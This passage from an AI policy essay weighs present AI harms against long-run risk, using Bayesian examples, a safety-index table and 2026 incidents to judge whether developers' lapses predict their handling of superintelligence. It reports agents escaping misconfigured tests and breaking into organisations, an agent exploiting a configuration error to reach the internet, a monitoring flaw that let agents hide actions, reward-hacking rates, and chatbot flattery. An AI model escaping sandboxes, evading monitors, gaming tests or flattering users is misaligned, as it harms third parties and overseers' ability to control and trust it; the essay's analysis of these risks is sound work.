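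A few remedies for one problem could make the other worse. If only a few licensed companies may train powerful models, governments can watch them more easily, but those companies become more powerful, which is what Gebru and Whittaker fear. If anyone may download and modify a powerful model, power is spread more widely, but nobody can recall the model after discovering that it is dangerous. People who agree that both problems are serious can therefore disagree about licences, depending on which problem they think is worse.

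Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, look for a law that would cover both the long-run risk and the present harms. They accept that rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary, but consider them "wholly incomplete" because AI also depends on markets for data, cloud computing and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. They propose a new expert agency to enforce safety testing, competition and data protection together. Such an agency could share staff and legal powers across these problems, but its director would still have to divide the budget between them.

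### Attempts to join the two camps

Scholars were trying to reconcile the two groups before ChatGPT existed. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the division a mistake and asked researchers to pay more attention to the connections between the two sets of concerns. Sætra and Danaher later warned that if the two sides could not hold a productive discussion, society might manage neither kind of risk.

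*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, made a more practical proposal based on the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons without trying to settle the underlying dispute. For example, someone who fears discrimination and someone who fears extinction could both support compulsory incident reports, even if each thought the other badly mistaken about AI.

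AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the effects of automated decisions, starts from present harms and comes close to this position. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that the organisation takes both current and long-term risks seriously, but they think predictions of superintelligence weaken the analysis and want policy to concentrate on accountability. Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of building resilience could attract similar support, because better security protects a hospital both from criminals using AI and from an AI agent acting on its own.

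Agreements of this kind are easiest when a measure requires little of either group, and harder to maintain over a proposal such as a ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks a halt is the only way to survive. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy would see little reason to use limited political influence to ban it when the same effort might restore Colorado's protection against discrimination.

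## What carelessness with present AI says about future safety

The companies that have released flattering chatbots and let agents out of badly sealed test environments are also trying to build superintelligence. Critics who disagree about almost everything else see this carelessness as a reason to doubt that the companies will manage to control a superintelligence. Today's problems are comparatively easy, because people can see them and developers can correct them after a bad release. Controlling a superintelligence would be harder and might allow no second attempt.

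Gary Marcus called present AI a dress rehearsal, and these critics think it is going badly. Their argument is about people and institutions rather than machines, so it doesn't support premises 2 and 3, that a superintelligence would have unintended goals and resist correction. It bears on premise 5, because a government that trusts developers to deal with dangers as they arise has less reason to act early.

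### The critics' versions

Marcus (2024), in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, points out that dozens of technology leaders signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, but none of them appears to have slowed down. In an interview published the same month as that article, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), he called Dario Amodei perhaps the worst culprit, for saying that AI might kill everyone within a few years while doing nothing to slow the race. That charge is weaker now that Amodei has proposed a slowdown, although Anthropic has kept releasing more capable models.

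Leaders who sign a warning and carry on may not believe it, or they may believe it and think they should carry on anyway. Marcus leans towards the first explanation, which would make their warnings poor evidence of danger. He suspects that executives talk about doomsday partly because they have no idea how to fix the harms their products already do. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström prefers the second explanation, which would mean that the leaders are knowingly risking everybody's lives. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he argues that they have spoken about the danger too often to be unaware of it.

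Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies with air traffic control in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. American controllers, they write, handle more than 44,000 flights a day, with about one fatal accident a year over the past two decades. After an accident, investigators write nearly two hundred pages on the aircraft, the crew, the airline and the weather. One such report traced an engine failure to a fatigue crack in a single fan blade with 32,636 flight cycles. Investigators also found 15 other cracked blades on engines of the same type. AI companies, by contrast, see a growing number of warning signs and reassure people that everything will probably turn out fine.

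The comparison with commercial aviation is a little unfair, because aviation is a mature industry that learned from thousands of deaths, and its early decades were much more dangerous. But AI developers may not get the same chance to learn from accidents, so they would need to have the safety habits of a mature industry before the kind of accident that usually leads people to adopt them.

Cryptography is a closer comparison in one respect, because a flaw in a code can stay hidden until somebody exploits it. Cryptographers therefore invite rivals to attack a new code before anyone relies on it. When the American government chose its current encryption standard, experts around the world spent two years trying to break the fifteen candidates. AI developers usually give outside testers far less time with a new model.

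### Acceptable risk in other fields

Yudkowsky and Soares cite two risk limits from other fields to show how far AI companies fall short. NASA accepts at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew, and the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the wartime atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. His estimate is 27 to 68 times NASA's limit and more than 30,000 times Compton's.

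NASA set the 1-in-270 limit for private companies' flights to the International Space Station, and it covers a whole mission of up to 210 days, not only the launch. Such a limit protects people only if somebody estimates the risk honestly, and NASA hasn't always done so. Before the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, some managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and everyone on board died in two of them, a rate of about 1 in 68.

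Compton's figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him, so it rests on his memory of events more than a decade earlier. Häggström uses the same episode to make nearly the opposite point. Three physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere concluded that it was very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström writes that the project went ahead with the first test in July 1945 despite this remaining doubt. However, the report is dated 1946, so its last sentence may not reflect what the physicists thought before the test.

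Häggström finds a statement similar to that sentence in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and that fully understanding these risks would take more research. It released the model anyway. The release turned out to be safe in this respect, as the bomb test did, but neither outcome showed that the people in charge knew enough beforehand.

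Amodei's estimate also isn't directly comparable to NASA's limit, which is the most risk NASA will accept on one mission. His estimate is a forecast for the whole technology, including misuse and the actions of every other company. A fair comparison would use the largest risk of extinction that Anthropic or OpenAI would accept when releasing a model, but neither has published a figure. The lack of a published limit is a more serious complaint than the ratio, because nobody can say that a company has exceeded its limit without knowing what the limit is.

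The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has named a personal limit, saying that a 2% chance of extinction would not be enough reason to stop developing AI, because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Even at NASA's 1 in 270, the total risk over 35 releases would be about 12%, which is within Amodei's range. The real total would probably be lower, because once one model has proved harmless, a slightly better one is less likely to be lethal. But a company that considers only its next release will still underestimate the total risk it is asking people to accept.

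Almost nobody has agreed to the risk from AI, whereas astronauts volunteer for theirs. Häggström doesn't think AI developers could ask for consent as doctors do, since giving each of eight billion people a veto would block nearly any large project. He wants voters to decide instead, in elections where AI risk is a central issue and the public understands it.

### How much a lapse should change our minds

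Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a developer is adequate, meaning that it would handle a far more capable system well enough to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose also that 30% of adequate developers and 80% of inadequate ones would commit some particular lapse today. Among 100 developers of each kind, 110 would commit the lapse, and only 30 of those would be adequate. Seeing the lapse therefore lowers our estimate that the developer is adequate from 50% to 27%. If the developer had not committed it, our estimate would have risen to 78%.

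The lapse lowers our estimate that the developer is adequate only because an adequate developer is less likely to have one (30%) than an inadequate developer (80%). If competition is so fierce that both have an 80% chance of the lapse, our estimate stays at 50%. If the chances are 70% and 80%, it falls only to 47%.

Developers can therefore defend themselves by saying that any company in their position would have done the same. But if competition makes even good companies careless now, it may well do so when the systems are more dangerous, since the pressure will not ease by itself. In that case, we should doubt that any company under such pressure will be careful enough.

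The number of lapses can also mislead when they share a cause. If ten lapses were independent and each had the 30% and 80% chances above, seeing all ten would lower our estimate from 50% to about 1 in 18,000. If one mistake caused all ten, they would count as one lapse, and our estimate would fall only to 27%. If they had three independent causes, it would fall to 5%.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model, so hundreds of them do not amount to hundreds of separate failures by OpenAI. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). To interpret that number, we would need to know how many different mistakes led to that activity and how many a less thorough company would have found, because a company that investigates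 itself carefully will have more incidents to report.

### Rushed releases

Marcus's best example is Microsoft, whose behavior he can compare before and after the market for chatbots took off. In 2016 it released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people online and was soon repeating Nazi slogans. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. In 2023 its new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Marcus says that this time Microsoft put "a few band-aids" on the product and rushed ahead, while its chief executive talked of making Google "dance".

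The people and stated principles were largely the same for Tay and Sydney, so Microsoft's different response to Sydney suggests that commercial pressure had made the company less cautious. But a careful company might also have withdrawn Tay and repaired Sydney. Tay was an experiment that broadcast its slogans to the public, while Sydney was a useful product whose strange conversations were private, and Microsoft could reduce them by making conversations shorter.

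A more troubling example comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It, reproduces a July 2025 headline about xAI's chatbot, Grok. The company had introduced a pornographic cartoon companion and won a contract from the American defence department while a version of Grok was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. Adding features and customers while the fault was still visible is stronger evidence about xAI's priorities than one offensive answer would be.

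### Broken and kept promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the best-known promise to put safety ahead of speed. The company pledged to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it might continue development if it had no significant lead over its competitors.

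OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, since a company that loses nothing by pausing needs no promise. If a company drops the promise as it becomes harder to keep, that is quite strong evidence of what the company will do under pressure. Anthropic can reply that pausing alone would have handed the lead to companies that care less about safety. That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Developers can be expected to reconsider their present promises for similar reasons.

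By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depend on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. None of the companies committed to going first or said what would start or end a pause.

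Companies have also kept some expensive commitments. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given in, so this counts in Anthropic's favour more than any statement of principle. The refusal is better evidence that Anthropic will turn down a customer than that it will stop developing a model, because stopping would put it at risk of falling behind its competitors.

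### The safety index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in up to six areas each and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the areas.

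| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Current harms" includes results on safety benchmarks, users' privacy, past incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. If the critics are right, companies that do badly on current harms should also do badly on existential safety, and the grades roughly fit that prediction. The three companies with the best grades on current harms are the only three that did not fail on existential safety.

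This pattern only weakly supports the inference, because other things could explain it. There are only nine companies, and the top three can afford large safety teams. A reviewer who admires a company's work in one area may also grade it generously in another. The grades also show that looking after present problems is not enough. Anthropic got a B- for current harms, but the reviewers considered the whole industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

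The index has other weaknesses. The Institute relies mainly on what companies disclose, cannot verify most of it, and accepts that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, which the Institute organised. Companies therefore lose marks partly for disagreeing with the Institute. Mistral, a French company that lets users download and modify its models, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit how it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

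Another limitation of the index is that its risk assessment grade didn't show how securely a company ran its tests. OpenAI tied for the highest grade, a C+, and led that area because of its broad tests of dangerous abilities and its work with outside testers. In July, days after the index came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of those tests. A company that tests more for dangerous abilities has more chances to lose control of them. To its credit, the Institute had also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before it used them widely, not afterwards.

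### Escapes, pauses and repairs

Other companies have made similar mistakes. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. A Meta model also got past another organisation's security in 2026.

These incidents are more relevant to the long-run risk than a chatbot's bad language, because developers would also have to keep a superintelligence within its limits. The incidents are not fully independent, because the developers had all begun testing agents that were much better at hacking than earlier models, with methods designed for weaker ones. Several companies making the same mistake within months suggests a fault in the industry's practices more than unusual carelessness at any one of them.

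In September, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had another escape when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This escape is more informative than the July incident because OpenAI already knew that its agents would look for such openings and had strong reason to close them.

OpenAI responded by pausing the training of its most capable models. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI reported that it had found no route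 to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported that they had found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review of an earlier version of the system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

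Just as the lapses lowered our estimate of the probability that OpenAI is adequate, the pause should raise it. Suppose an adequate company has a 60% chance of pausing after such an incident, and an inadequate one a 30% chance. Starting from the 27% in the earlier example, a pause raises the estimate to 43%. But OpenAI was also facing investigations and bad publicity, which might push either kind of company to pause. If that pressure made both kinds equally likely to pause, the estimate would stay at 27%. Excusing a company's lapses because of competition would be inconsistent with giving it full credit for a pause that outside pressure might explain.

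According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time in *AI #195*.

The new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of reward hacking in independent tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in 25 scenarios where a model could cheat, Astra did so 0.8% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

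This is some evidence that OpenAI learned from its failures, although a model might also have behaved better because it recognised the tests. Some companies' models cheated more than ten times as often as others', which we would not expect if competition made care impossible, since the companies all compete in the same market. Part of this difference may come from comparing different kinds of product, since Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line. Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text it read, so it would be wrong to conclude that Google neglects safety in general.

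Frontier developers have also begun to let outsiders see more. Since the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI has agreed to "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. How much we learn from these evaluators will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish what they find.

### Which lapses reveal most

A lapse is good evidence against a developer if a competent and careful one would probably have avoided it. That is more likely when avoiding it would have been cheap, when the developer had already received a warning, and when the lapse involves a skill or habit that controlling a superintelligence would also require. The table gives invented but plausible figures for a reader who starts at 50%:

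| Lapse | Chance if the developer is adequate | Chance if it is not | Estimate after the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular chatbot sometimes produces offensive text | 80% | 85% | 48% |
| The company drops a costly pledge | 50% | 80% | 38% |
| Agents escape from a test | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Agents escape again after a serious warning | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| The company hides an escape from its victims | 5% | 40% | 11% |

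Offensive text is near the top because preventing it is a different job from alignment. Millions of people try to provoke a popular chatbot, and developers must decide what counts as offensive as well as how to stop it. A company could be bad at preventing offensive text and still be excellent at detecting deception, or it could prevent offensive text well with a filter that doesn't change the model's goals. Most misuse, such as deepfake fraud, is equally uninformative about future safety.

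Avoiding some everyday faults, such as the flattery that ChatGPT learned from users' ratings in 2025, takes the same skill as alignment. OpenAI's response matters more than the original fault. Withdrawing the update was a good sign, but a company that removed the flattery without changing how it used ratings would have learned very little.

Concealment is the worst failure because a careful company loses relatively little by telling the truth, and because people need to hear about problems to correct them. The break-in at RubyGems, for example, became public only months later. If OpenAI knew about it for most of that time, the delay would be among the worst marks on its record. If OpenAI discovered it only during its later review, the failure was in monitoring, which is a different but still serious problem.

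Companies can also make it harder for employees to report problems. The Future of Life Institute says Meta undermines its reasonable written whistleblowing policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI has also had such agreements, including the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. An engineer who expects punishment for reporting a small fault today is less likely to report a large one later.

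### Whether higher stakes would bring more care

People who are careless about small matters are often careful about large ones. A surgeon with a messy office may still count every instrument after an operation. Developers might likewise tolerate faults in a chatbot but take every precaution with a system that could kill everyone.

A surgeon takes more care in the operating theatre than elsewhere because she has been trained to, other people check her work, and she loses little by being slow. AI developers, by contrast, expect to be in a race when the stakes are highest. Cal Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, argues that belief in enormous stakes makes these companies more reckless, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames this attitude for the experiment that led to the Hugging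 Face attack, though he accepts that OpenAI's plan to sell shares may have added to the pressure for a good score.

Häggström suggests that the leaders of AI companies think somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't, that it is important for humanity that their own company gets there first, that they can handle the danger, and that the market rewards speed. The first two motives become stronger as the technology becomes more powerful. In his short history of the industry, DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everybody's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. On this account, worry about who would control the technology led people to start more competing companies.

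The pauses in 2026 are evidence on the other side, because OpenAI did become more cautious after a frightening incident. But it paused for only days or weeks, and its own agents had already broken out. It is much harder to know whether OpenAI would pause for a year over an ambiguous warning while a rival caught up. The dropped pledges are the best evidence we have about that.

Developers may still learn from smaller failures before the stakes become so high. Even in aviation, carefully investigating one failure sometimes doesn't prevent the next. The cracked fan blade that Yudkowsky and Soares use to illustrate good practice failed in 2018 and killed a passenger, after investigators had already examined the failure of a blade of the same type in 2016. Their work did lead to inspections that found more cracked blades before they broke. AI companies can learn in the same way as long as an escaped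 system does limited harm, so it matters whether they are fixing the causes of failures fast enough to be ready for a system whose harm would not be limited.

### Careful developers with careless rivals

An excellent safety record at one company would not show that superintelligence will be built safely, because a less careful rival might build it first. If five companies were close to building it, and each had an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five were careful enough would be only about 33%. The chances are not independent, since the companies hire from the same pool and copy one another's methods. But if the worst company mattered most, an average grade for the industry would still understate the risk.

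Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can't count on careless companies being incompetent and falling behind, because cutting corners is often competitive. Volkswagen and Boeing are still huge companies, even though Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and Boeing managers played down problems with the flight control system of the 737 MAX, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

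Carelessness eventually proved expensive for Volkswagen and Boeing. The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months, and Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2019. But these penalties came only after people had died and outsiders had found out why. A careless AI company could also benefit at first, and after a permanent loss of control, nobody would be left to penalize it.

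Some people at the more careful AI companies conclude that they must stay ahead of the careless ones. This argument is sound only if the race cannot be slowed for everybody, and companies that benefit from racing are poor judges of that. Suppose a superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if a careful developer builds it and a 40% risk if a careless one does. If somebody is certain to build it, we should want the careful developer to get there first. But a 20% risk is still appalling, and by racing, the careful developer may cause everyone to reach superintelligence sooner and with less preparation.

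Rules that apply to every developer would make being careful less of a competitive disadvantage. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration can already ground an airline's aircraft, so passengers don't have to judge whether its managers are conscientious.
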